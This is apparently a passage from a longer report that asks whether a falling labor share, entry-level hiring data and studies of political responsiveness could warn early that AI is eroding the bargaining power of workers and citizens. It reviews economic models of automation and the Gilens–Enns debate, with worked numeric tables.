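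The dispute over housing mainly concerns countries other than the United States. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) pointed out in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* that national accounts define the corporate sector differently. In the United States it contains very little housing and no self-employed people, while in many other countries it contains some of both. After removing housing and making the definitions comparable, they found little decline in most advanced economies outside the United States, though the American decline remained. Their finding is compatible with that of Koh and colleagues if intellectual property grew more in the United States than elsewhere. It also means that rising rents would have been at least partly responsible for a worldwide alarm based on the unadjusted figures.

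All of this work concerns the decline before 2020. The later fall is harder to attribute to a change in accounting, because the current series treats intellectual property the same way throughout. Faster investment in intellectual property could still lower the share, but only a very large increase could alone explain the drop from 54.7 to 52.9 percent. Businesses would have had to invest an extra 3.4 percent or so of their output within a year, raising their intellectual property investment by roughly half.

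The return on capital, meaning profit as a percentage of the capital that earns it, also suggests that owners are getting more for what they own. Phillips quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return in the nonfinancial corporate sector was high by historical standards and had shifted upward after the pandemic. Counting software as investment doesn't necessarily explain this, because it adds to the stock of capital as well as to profits. But the measured return could be too high if companies own valuable things that statisticians still don't count, such as customer data.

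The earlier decline in the American labor share was probably smaller than the headline series shows. Most of the fall since 2020 seems to reflect a real drop in the share of business output that workers received.

### A real fall need not be a loss of leverage

The worker in the earlier example earned 35 out of an output of 100, with a fallback of 40 for her employer and 10 for herself. Suppose the employer can rent a machine for 60 that needs an operator and raises output to 180 when she runs it. If she leaves, the employer returns the machine and is back to producing 40. The surplus is now 180 − 60 − 40 − 10 = 70, and she gets her fallback plus half the surplus, or 10 + 35 = 45.

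Her wage has risen from 35 to 45, and the part that comes from leverage has risen from 25 to 35. But her share of output has fallen from 35 to 25 percent, because the machine's owner receives 60. The machine in the original example, which could do most of her job without her, also lowered the labor share, to 15 percent, so someone who sees only the falling share can't tell which kind of machine was introduced.

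Automation can therefore lower the labor share with or without reducing workers' leverage. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed roughly half of the global decline they measured to cheaper equipment, which encouraged companies to use more of it in place of labor. That is closer to the case in which workers lose leverage. But the result depends on machines being unusually good substitutes for workers, and many other estimates of substitutability are lower.

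Trade is another explanation. Elsby and colleagues found that the labor share fell most in the US industries where competition from imports increased most, and they considered the offshoring of labor-intensive work a leading explanation. American workers lose leverage when their employer can move production abroad, but workers abroad gain some, and the employer still needs as much human labor as before. An indicator of the bargaining power of people in general should therefore ignore this shift in leverage, but an indicator for American workers should include it.

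Market concentration, meaning that a few companies make a larger share of sales, is harder to classify. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, 2020) found that sales had moved towards very productive companies that spend an unusually small part of their revenue on pay. The labor share inside the typical company changed much less. The national labor share can therefore fall even if no worker's position with respect to her own employer has changed. Concentration can also leave workers with fewer employers to choose from. This worsens their fallback options and lowers their pay, even though their employer would lose as much as before if they left.

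Weaker unions affect leverage in another way. The employer may need its workers as a group as much as before, but the workers are less able to stop work together. If they can't do so, they have leverage they cannot use, like the farm hands at harvest time.

*The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) offers the most direct evidence on bargaining. It estimates labor rents, the pay American workers earn above the going rate for similar people, by adding up the extra pay from belonging to a union, working for a large company or working in a high-paying industry. These rents are close to the part of the wage that exceeds a worker's fallback. They fell from about 12 percent of the output of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6 percent in the 2010s, enough to account for most of the decline in that sector's labor share.

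Stansbury and Summers prefer this explanation to rising monopoly power partly because it also explains why very low US unemployment in the years before the pandemic didn't cause a surge in wages and prices. We would expect that result if workers had little power to demand raises, but not obviously if monopolies were raising their prices. They also found that profits rose more, and pay rose less, in industries where workers had lost more power.

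If these estimates are right, leverage halved while the labor share fell by a much smaller proportion, so the labor share is a rather insensitive measure of leverage. But unions did not decline in isolation, which weakens the argument. The threat of automation or of moving production abroad may be one reason workers stopped winning the extra pay, so these rival explanations could partly account for the decline of worker power itself.

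These estimates can't all be right. Intellectual property is said to explain the entire US decline, lost worker power most of it, and cheaper equipment half of the global decline. Differences between countries suggest that causes that were stronger in the United States, such as the collapse of private-sector unions, mattered more than technology that every rich country adopted. But the same technology can do more damage where unions are weak. On a moderate reading, American workers lost some leverage after 1980, but new laws or stronger unions could still restore most of it.

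### Did AI cause the 2026 low?

The decline began about two decades before companies could buy AI that writes reports or computer code, so AI cannot explain most of it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and cautious hiring after companies overhired following the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mainly added to the concentration of gains in a few companies.

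Daco does not find this reassuring, and says the labor share could fall even below 50 percent. In the 1990s the gains from computers also went first to a handful of companies, then spread as software became cheaper, and wages rose afterward. He sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

Phillips's evidence, however, is about what AI has added to output, and the option of using a machine can hold down wages even if no one uses it. Companies that expect AI to do a job soon might already be refusing raises for that job, and productivity figures would not show it. He mentions researchers who think that AI is already squeezing pay. The national labor share can't show whether they are right, because it combines jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't.

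Rising prices account for much of the latest drop in the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) initially reported that in the second quarter of 2026 hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent and productivity at 1.4 percent, so unit labor costs rose at 1.3 percent. The labor share fell by 0.8 points that quarter, which implies that the price of business output was rising at about 7 percent a year. Roytburg describes oil-driven inflation that spring and summer. If prices had risen at an annual rate of 2 percent, the labor share would have fallen by about 0.1 points.

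An oil shock shifts income to oil producers and to companies that raise their prices before they raise pay. Both shifts can happen even if employers need workers as much as before. The next pay negotiations could show whether workers have lost leverage, because workers who have it usually win back lost purchasing power. The third-quarter figures imply that hourly compensation was still rising at only about 2.8 percent, which is little sign of catching up, but one quarter is far too short a test.

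### How often would it raise a false alarm?

Business cycles move the labor share even when nobody's long-run bargaining power changes. Early in a recession, employers are slow to cut wages or dismiss people they may want back, so sales fall faster than pay and the labor share tends to rise. Early in the recovery, output grows before employers hire more people or raise pay, so the share falls. A warning triggered by a fall over one or two years would therefore tend to come just as conditions were improving for workers. A recession could also delay a genuine warning by temporarily pushing the share up.

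Accounting changes are less frequent but can be larger. When statisticians began counting software and research as investment, they changed the level and slope of the entire labor share series. Anyone who had set an alarm threshold of, say, 60 percent would then have needed a new one. A fairly simple remedy is to compute the share by both the old and new methods, with and without depreciation, and distrust any signal that appears in only one version.

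Revisions are a more routine nuisance. The table compares earlier and later estimates for the same quarters. The rates are annual ones.

| Figure | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share, first quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Labor share, second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Change in unit labor costs, third quarter of 2025 | −1.8% | +1.0% |
| Change in unit labor costs, fourth quarter of 2025 | +2.8% | +4.4% |
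| Change in unit labor costs, third quarter of 2026 | −0.7% | −2.0% |

The two earlier labor share figures come from Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, and from Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*. Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3* reports both estimates for each of the 2025 quarters, and Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026. That last revision followed an upgrade to economic growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, described in Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

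The revision for the third quarter of 2025 turned a fall in labor costs into a rise. It was equivalent to about 0.4 points of labor share, as much as the share typically moved in a quarter during the year to mid-2026, so a single quarter's figure is almost useless as a signal. Over that whole year the share fell 1.8 points, several times more than any of these revisions, so the fall is unlikely to be revised away.

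Another reason a record low makes a poor trigger is that new lows are common in a series that drifts downward, and each one sets off a new alarm about the same decline. Phillips recalls employers scrambling for workers in the hiring rush after the first pandemic shutdowns, when the labor share was far below its 2000 level. Workers evidently still had leverage after two decades of decline.

Comparing the labor share's average over a full business cycle with its average over the previous cycle would remove most of these false alarms, because an oil shock or a revision would barely change the average. But cycles often last five to ten years, and waiting for one to end would shorten the usable lead time.

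## Would the labor share fall early enough if AI replaced human work?

Averaging the labor share over whole business cycles would avoid most false alarms, but it takes years. That delay is acceptable only if the share starts to fall long before people permanently lose their bargaining power. Economists who model very capable AI disagree about whether it would. In some of their models the share declines for years before wages collapse, and in others it can stay level, or even rise, until shortly before the collapse.

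### Work as a set of tasks

Most of these models treat production as a list of tasks. An accountant, for example, copies figures, checks them against invoices, notices what looks odd and explains the result to a client. Machines can do some of these tasks and only people can do the rest, but machines can do more of them as technology improves.

When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it compete for the remaining work, which lowers wages. But output also becomes cheaper, so employers want more of the tasks that still need people, which raises wages. New tasks may also appear, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

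In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new tasks offer lasting protection. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. This seemingly new job consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before. An AI that had mastered those steps could do prompt engineering from the day the job first existed.

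### Ten times as many machines

The simplest way to see what more machines do to the labor share is a formula in which the ease of swapping machines for people stays constant:

labor's share ÷ capital's share = *c* × (*L* ÷ *K*)^*ρ*

Here *L* is the amount of human work, *K* is machine capacity and *c* is a constant. The exponent *ρ* is negative if machines mostly complement people and positive if they mostly replace them. Suppose the labor share is 60 percent, so the ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and machine capacity then grows tenfold. Before the increase, output was 100 and total wages were 60.

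| *ρ* | New ratio | Labor share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (complement) | 1.5 × 10 = 15 | 94% | 156 | 146 |
| 0 (neutral) | 1.5 | 60% | 251 | 151 |
| 0.5 (replace) | 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.47 | 32% | 348 | 112 |

With *ρ* at −1, the number of people limits output. If a restaurant has ten times as many ovens but no more cooks, another cook is much more useful than another oven, so most of the income goes to cooks. With *ρ* at 0.5, the extra machines do much of the work themselves. Wages rise in every row because the machines here become more numerous without gaining new abilities.

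Past data do not show which row applies. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*), which is 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three rows. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites studies that put it between 0.5 and 1.5, and estimates 0.92 for the United States. Ten times as many machines would raise the labor share to about 65 percent if the elasticity is 0.92, but lower it to 41 percent if it is 1.5.

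The formula also hides the most important part, because *c* changes whenever machines learn a new task. In Korinek and Suh's version, with *ρ* at −1,

labor's share ÷ capital's share = (tasks only people can do ÷ tasks machines can do)² × (*K* ÷ *L*).

Suppose machines can do half of all tasks. One unit of machine capacity does as much as one worker in any of those tasks, and there are 1.5 units per worker. The labor share is again 60 percent. Machine capacity then grows tenfold, and after that machines become able to do more tasks.

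| Machine capacity per worker | Tasks machines can do | Labor share | Wage (start = 100) | Output lost if half the workers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 60% | 100 | 38% |
| 15 | 50% | 94% | 244 | 48% |
| 15 | 75% | 63% | 434 | 38% |
| 15 | 90% | 16% | 170 | 14% |
| 15 | 94% | 6% | 69 | 6% |

When machines can do 75 percent of tasks, the labor share is slightly higher than at the start and wages have more than quadrupled. Anyone relying on either figure would conclude that workers were doing very well. But once machines can do only another 19 percent of tasks, wages fall below their starting level, and a worker earns exactly what a unit of machine capacity earns.

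The last column comes close to measuring leverage, and it follows the labor share fairly closely because in a competitive market workers earn what their last hour adds to output. If 1 percent of work stops, output therefore falls by 1 percent times the labor share. At least in this model, the share is a good gauge of how much the economy currently needs workers. But it is a coincident indicator and contains no information about which tasks machines will learn next.

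It can also understate what workers could achieve together. In the bottom row, a walkout by half of them cuts output by only 6 percent, but a walkout by all of them would stop production because 6 percent of tasks still need a person.

### The path of wages and the labor share under very capable AI

Korinek and Suh extend this analysis over time. Automation tends to lower wages once machines can do most tasks, while saving and investment raise wages by giving people more machines to work with. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all starting from a labor share of 66 percent.

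If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow at roughly 2 percent and the labor share declines a little. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, automation advances quickly, then slows as machines take over the remaining hard tasks. Wages collapse early, but investment eventually makes workers scarce again and wages start recovering around year nine.

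The labor share would give some warning in the 20-year case. Their equations imply that, as long as wages are flat, the share falls in proportion to the tasks that only people can do. After five years, a quarter of those tasks have been automated, so if wages were no higher than at the start, the share would have dropped from 66 to about 49 percent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four cases, also describes a dramatic decline in the share as automation proceeds. The previous table looked much more reassuring because investment ran far ahead of automation.

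But the labor share could fall in much the same way whether wages were going to keep rising or collapse. Korinek and Suh also work out the long-run outcome if some tasks always remain for humans. With the parameter values from their simulations, the labor share settles at a constant level if machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow forever but more slowly than output, so the share tends to zero. (The paper gives the limit in this case as one, but its own growth rates imply zero.) Above 18 percent, the share also tends to zero, but wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

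Scarce resources make the outcome worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow case, and labor stops being scarce after about 25 years.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about the labor share with a different argument. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while live music is probably supplementary. If AI can do any task given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. No worker can then earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace her. Output keeps growing with computing power but wages do not, so the labor share tends to zero.

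The labor share could fall quickly. If AI could do all work, and the available computers could do as much of it as all people combined, the labor share would be 50 percent. If computing power then doubled every year, the share would fall to 33 percent after one year, then to 20, 11 and 6 percent over the next three, even if nobody's pay fell.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less. He concedes that the argument weakens if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. The zone is the workers' fallback in bargaining, and it has value only if whoever controls the land lets them use it. Workers could also earn more and still have less leverage. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse,"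 he writes, but in the world he models nobody would notice much.

How much warning people get depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, employers start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, workers move gradually to others, and total wages rise throughout. If employers have enough computing power but lack a good enough algorithm, they adopt one as soon as it appears. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn large premiums, but their wages drop abruptly once it can. The labor share could therefore stay high until AI can do the last few of these tasks. Restrepo expects that the transition may combine the two cases, and the balance between them matters more for early warning than his result about the long run.

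### Can a falling share be good news?

Autor and Kausik think the labor share usually falls early enough, at least for pay. The average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour. Automation lowers the share and raises output per hour, so it can raise or lower the wage. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker. In the second table above, with 15 units of capacity per worker, wages peak at a share of about 63 percent. Automation raises wages until the share falls to that level, then reduces them.

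They estimate that the labor share in the United States and eleven other rich countries is still above the level at which wages peak. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 percent to 59.4 percent, for example) would raise wages by 2.4 percent. The decline in the share accounts for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The argument assumes that technology caused the decline. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if employers gained market power instead, a lower share would simply mean lower wages. This may be true of much of the US decline, since Stansbury and Summers estimate that workers' loss of power explains most of the fall in the corporate labor share.

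The estimates also depend on the unit used to measure capital, which is harder to defend. The fitted formula implies that giving machines more tasks raises output whenever there is more than one unit of capital per hour of work. For the United States the unit is a dollar, and the result corresponds to roughly $200 of capital per hour worked, so the gain looks large. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars, with the same elasticity, would give 0.2 units per hour, and the same fall in the labor share would then appear to reduce wages. There is no particular reason to treat a dollar of machinery as equivalent to an hour of work. The theorem still holds, but the evidence that actual countries are above the peak seems weak, and the US data end in 2019, before companies could buy the AI in question.

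Even if the estimates are right, they concern pay rather than bargaining power. If wages doubled while the labor share halved, the economy would lose a smaller share of its output than before if some workers stopped working, as the last column of the table illustrates. Autor and Kausik seem to share some of this worry, since they point to mineral-rich states with low labor shares and poor records of democratic freedom.

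### Faster signals from hiring

The national labor share may not change if AI shifts income from some workers to others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models AI as something that workers build. As AI improves, wages rise faster than output for the people who build it and fall for the people it can replace. If AI companies compete with one another, they pay out all their revenue as wages, so the labor share in the model stays at 100 percent even as the replaceable workers grow poorer.

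Young workers in office jobs might be such a group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in August 2025 and since revised) tracks them in payroll records from ADP. Its main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do and compares employment by age.

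Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent.

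The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has hardly changed. This roughly matches the bargaining example. Once the employer's fallback exceeds 90, a newcomer gets no offer, while employees with contracts and experience keep their jobs and wages.

Several other explanations are possible.

- Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which discouraged hiring. In a reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect employment overall but find little evidence that they explain why entry-level hiring suffered most. The gap also went on widening long after rates had peaked.
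- Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out those companies and all computer occupations.
- Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what universities teach.
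- Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT.
- ADP's clients may be unusual. National surveys show a smaller gap, although in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

The best evidence that AI is responsible is that losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as an aid. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions similar findings by other researchers in the United States and Britain. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr sees some evidence that AI has made it harder for young people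 to enter certain occupations, but little sign of displacement across the economy. That seems a fair reading, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader estimate, covering white-collar workers of all ages, by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. About 31.9 million such jobs exist, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the missing workers are people employers never hired. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed in the economy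 as a whole.

The shortfall is 4.5 percent of expected jobs, but its size depends heavily on the assumed trend. It would vanish if the true trend since 2019 had been about two-thirds of a percentage point slower each year. Some slowing is plausible, since labor force growth was near zero in 2025, as Barr (2026) noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* But a shortage of workers would not by itself explain why white-collar jobs declined while other jobs grew. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain it, and the researchers name both. Job postings are weaker evidence than payrolls, partly because AI makes it easy for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

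Slow hiring also affects people who have jobs. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an adviser to three presidents, who argues that tight job markets give workers options and let them demand better wages. An employee's best fallback is often another job offer, so she loses leverage when offers become scarce, even if her pay stays the same.

These signals could appear well before the labor share visibly falls. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs would normally earn 2 percent of all pay. If a 19 percent employment gap reduced their earnings by the same fraction, total pay would fall by about 0.4 percent and the labor share by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from a data revision. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also updates the main payroll results every month on a public dashboard. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the readings to April 2026,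 employment of the youngest workers in highly exposed jobs was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year. The average monthly change of −0.3 percent was too noisy to rely on, so a usable reading needs about a year of data.

Confirming the signal takes much longer. The divergence was nearly three years old when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it, and more than a year later economists still disagree about its cause. Even if they agreed, they still wouldn't know what it means for everyone else. Experienced workers may be affected next, or their knowledge may remain hard to copy and become more valuable as fewer newcomers acquire it.

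### How much lead time each model implies

Suppose a five-point fall in the labor share triggers the warning. None of these models describes how people could lose the political means to reverse their losses, so none has a point of no return in the full sense. A rough substitute is the moment when wages reach the level of a machine's earnings.

In Korinek and Suh's 20-year case, the labor share falls five points within about two years. They show that wages fall soonest if nobody invests in additional machines, and with their numbers wages would then bottom out around year 11. The five-point fall would therefore come at least nine years before wages bottom out. In the five-year case, the labor share falls five points within about six months, and wages collapse two and a half years later.

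| Model | What the labor share does | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | Falls from the start | At least 9 years |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 5 years | Falls from the start | About 2.5 years |
| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation, then slow progress | Falls early | Short, but wages later recover |
| Restrepo, computing power is scarce | Falls gradually towards zero | No general wage collapse |
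| Restrepo, algorithms are scarce | May stay high until the last bottlenecks go | Possibly none |
| Autor and Kausik, share above the wage peak | Falls while wages rise | False alarm, as far as pay is concerned |
| Jackson and Kanik, competitive AI companies | Does not move | Missed alarm for replaceable workers |

If it takes three years to rule out a business cycle or an accounting change, and another three to pass a remedy, the 20-year case leaves at least three years to spare, but the five-year case falls three and a half years short. Even a remedy that legislators had passed in advance would come about six months late in the five-year case, because the signal takes three years to confirm and the lead time is only about two and a half. A looser threshold would hardly help, because causes other than AI could trigger it. The share fell by 1.8 points in the year to mid-2026, partly because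 of an oil shock.

The labor share is most likely to fail as a warning when investment in machines runs ahead of what the machines can do, or when progress depends on a few difficult algorithms. People who still do the bottleneck tasks are then scarce and well paid, so the labor share looks healthy. A sustained fall is a reason to look more closely at why employers need people less, but there is reason to keep looking even when the share is stable. The labor share also wouldn't show whether governments had stopped needing people before employers did.

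## Can political responsiveness studies show that citizens are losing influence?

Political scientists compare what people tell pollsters they want with what the legislature then enacts. This comparison might show whether a government still needs its citizens. The best-known study concluded that most Americans have almost no influence over policy, but a reanalysis published in May 2026 found that the data cannot support this conclusion. It also gives reason to doubt that the method would detect a real loss of influence.

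### Responsiveness and congruence

Responsiveness is the slope in a simple equation, which Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes as

policy = α + β × preferences + error.

Here "preferences" means how many people support a proposal, and "policy" means whether it becomes law. The slope β is how much a proposal's chance of becoming law rises with support. The intercept α covers whatever makes proposals likely or unlikely to become law regardless of support. If proposals with 20 percent support become law as often as those with 80 percent, β is zero.

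Congruence, a simpler measure, is how often policy matches what the majority wants. It can be high even if policymakers ignore the majority. In an example that goes back to the political scientist Martin Gilens, a society faces ten issues, and the richest tenth of the population disagrees with everyone else on some of them.

| Society | Issues in dispute | Disputes that average citizens win | Issues on which they get their way |
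|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 7 of 10 |

Average citizens in the first society have no influence. They get their way 80 percent of the time because the rich happen to agree with them. If this society turned into the third, citizens would gain some influence but congruence would fall from 80 to 70 percent, so a warning system based on congruence would give a false alarm. If the second society turned into the first, citizens would lose all their influence and congruence would stay at 80 percent. A warning system therefore needs to track β, which is much harder to measure than congruence.

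### Gilens's 1,779 proposals

Gilens collected 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether it became law within four years. Researchers usually call people at the 90th percentile "the affluent", but in 2022 that meant a household income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn. People at this income are not the very rich, whose preferences differ more from the public's.

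Across all the proposals, the slope was 0.31 for the poor (the 10th percentile) and 0.49 for the affluent. Both slopes are in log-odds, so their relative sizes matter more than the numbers themselves. But poor and affluent people largely like and dislike the same proposals. The correlation between their levels of support is 0.84, and between those of the middle and the affluent it is 0.94. So the poor would appear to have influence even if Congress listened only to the affluent.

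(A correlation of 0.94 does not mean that the two groups agree 94 percent of the time, as the podcast Strength In Numbers put it. If affluent support were always exactly 30 points higher, the correlation would be a perfect 1, and the groups could still often be on opposite sides of a majority vote.)

Gilens solved this by keeping only the proposals on which support in the two groups being compared differed by more than 10 percentage points. That left 723 proposals for comparing the poor with the affluent. On these, the slope was 0.02 for the poor, which is practically zero, and 0.46 for the affluent. The middle did no better than the poor, with a slope of −0.01 on the 322 proposals where its support differed from that of the affluent by more than 10 points.

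In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page instead used a single statistical model that included average citizens, the affluent and organised interest groups. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial effects of their own on policy, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Bashir (2015) notes that several journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not say so.

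Critics objected well before 2026. Bashir used simulations to argue that a model of this kind could produce extreme and wrong results when the groups' preferences are so similar. Gilens replied by defending the estimate that he and Page had reported for average citizens (0.03, with a standard error of 0.08). *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argued instead that the proposals the middle likes most are usually also the ones the affluent like most, so policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that such coincidental agreement is no substitute for influence.

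Gilens was right about this as far as bargaining power is concerned, since people who get what they want only because someone else wants it too have no way to get it once that person's wishes change. But his answer assumes that average citizens had almost no influence, and Enns directly challenged that finding in 2026.

### How discarding agreement hides influence

Keeping only proposals on which support among the poor and the affluent differs by at least 10 points leaves two sets, those the affluent like more and those the poor like more. Because of this gap, the poor's support tends to be low in the first set and high in the second. Proposals in the first set also pass more often, for reasons nobody has established. When the sets are combined, many proposals with little support among the poor pass and many with a lot of support fail. This weakens the measured relationship between the poor's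 support and whether a proposal passes, even if their support helps a proposal within each set. A trend that appears within separate groups but disappears or reverses when they are combined is called Simpson's paradox.

Four invented proposals are enough to produce it.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 40% |
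| B | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 40% |

When A, B, C and D are taken together, the poor seem to have no influence, because the average chance of passing is 40 percent whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of the poor are in favor. But of the two that the affluent prefer, A and B, B has 30 percentage points more support among the poor and a 10-point better chance of passing. The same is true of D compared with C, the two that the poor prefer.

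Suppose the government gives both groups equal weight, so that every 6 points of support in either group add 1 point to the chance of passing. Suppose also that proposals A and B each get 10 extra points for some other reason, such as the backing of lobbyists. These assumptions produce the numbers in the table, but someone using Gilens's method would wrongly report that the government listens to the affluent and ignores the poor.

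Enns ran the same test on a realistic scale. He generated 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled Gilens's in every important respect, including the higher success rate of proposals that the affluent prefer. In these datasets the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 each. He then applied Gilens's method and took the median result. He also corrected the real data in two ways. One correction added a group intercept, which lets proposals that the affluent prefer have a higher chance of passing at any level of support. The other discarded proposals until the two sets had the same distribution of support.

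| Analysis of proposals with a preference gap | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's method, real data | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Gilens's method, simulated equal influence | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Group intercept added, real data | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Matched sets, real data | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so Gilens would have obtained about the same result if the poor had mattered just as much as the affluent. The difference between slopes of 0.02 and 0.33 is also large in practice. With a slope of 0.02, raising support among the poor from 20 to 80 percent increases a proposal's chance of passing from 34 to 35 percent. With the corrected slope of 0.33, the same increase doubles the chance for proposals that the poor prefer, from about 14 to 28 percent.

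The evidence is a little weaker for middle-income citizens. Enns obtained a slope of 0.66 with matched sets, but with a group intercept the slope was only 0.25 and not statistically significant.

The original method also gives implausible results for other groups, which is another reason to distrust it. When researchers applied it to men and women, they found that women's support had no effect or a negative effect on policy. When Enns applied it to political parties, he found no clear response to Democrats or independents. Congress is unlikely to have ignored women for two decades, since they are more than half of the population and more likely to vote than men. In almost every case, the missing influence reappeared after Enns's corrections.

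### What the correction leaves open

The four proposals in the table also fit a government that ignores the poor. If every 3 points of affluent support add 1 point to the chance of passing, and nothing else matters, the chances are again 40, 50, 30 and 40 percent. Among proposals that the affluent prefer, support in the two groups rises together, so the poor appear to have influence even though only the affluent do.

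Enns found the same problem in his simulations. The corrected slope for the poor was still 0.31 when only the affluent had influence, and the corrected slope for the affluent was 0.29 when only the poor had influence. The real estimates of 0.33 and 0.31 are therefore compatible with equal influence, with no influence for the poor and with no influence for the affluent. Enns says that the data do not show which of these is true.

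This is a serious problem for early warning. Suppose the poor and the affluent start out with equal influence, and then the poor lose all of theirs to the affluent. The corrected slope for the poor would fall only from about 0.32 to about 0.31, so it would miss the loss. Gilens's original method would not detect the loss either, because it would already have shown a slope of zero when the poor still had equal influence.

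Differences in affluent support cannot fully explain why proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns estimates that a proposal that half of the poor support has about a 45 percent chance of passing if the affluent like it more than the poor do, and a 20 percent chance if they like it less. Affluent influence could account for that difference. But proposals that half of the affluent support pass about 38 percent of the time if the poor like them less and 24 percent of the time if the poor like them more, even though affluent support is the same in both cases.

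Either politicians actively avoid what the poor want, which seems unlikely, or something else favors the proposals that the affluent happen to prefer. The political scientist Robert Erikson, whom Enns cites, suggested in 2015 that proposals popular with lower-income people face a more difficult political environment. Organized interests, very rich donors, politicians' own views and the many ways to block a law could all contribute.

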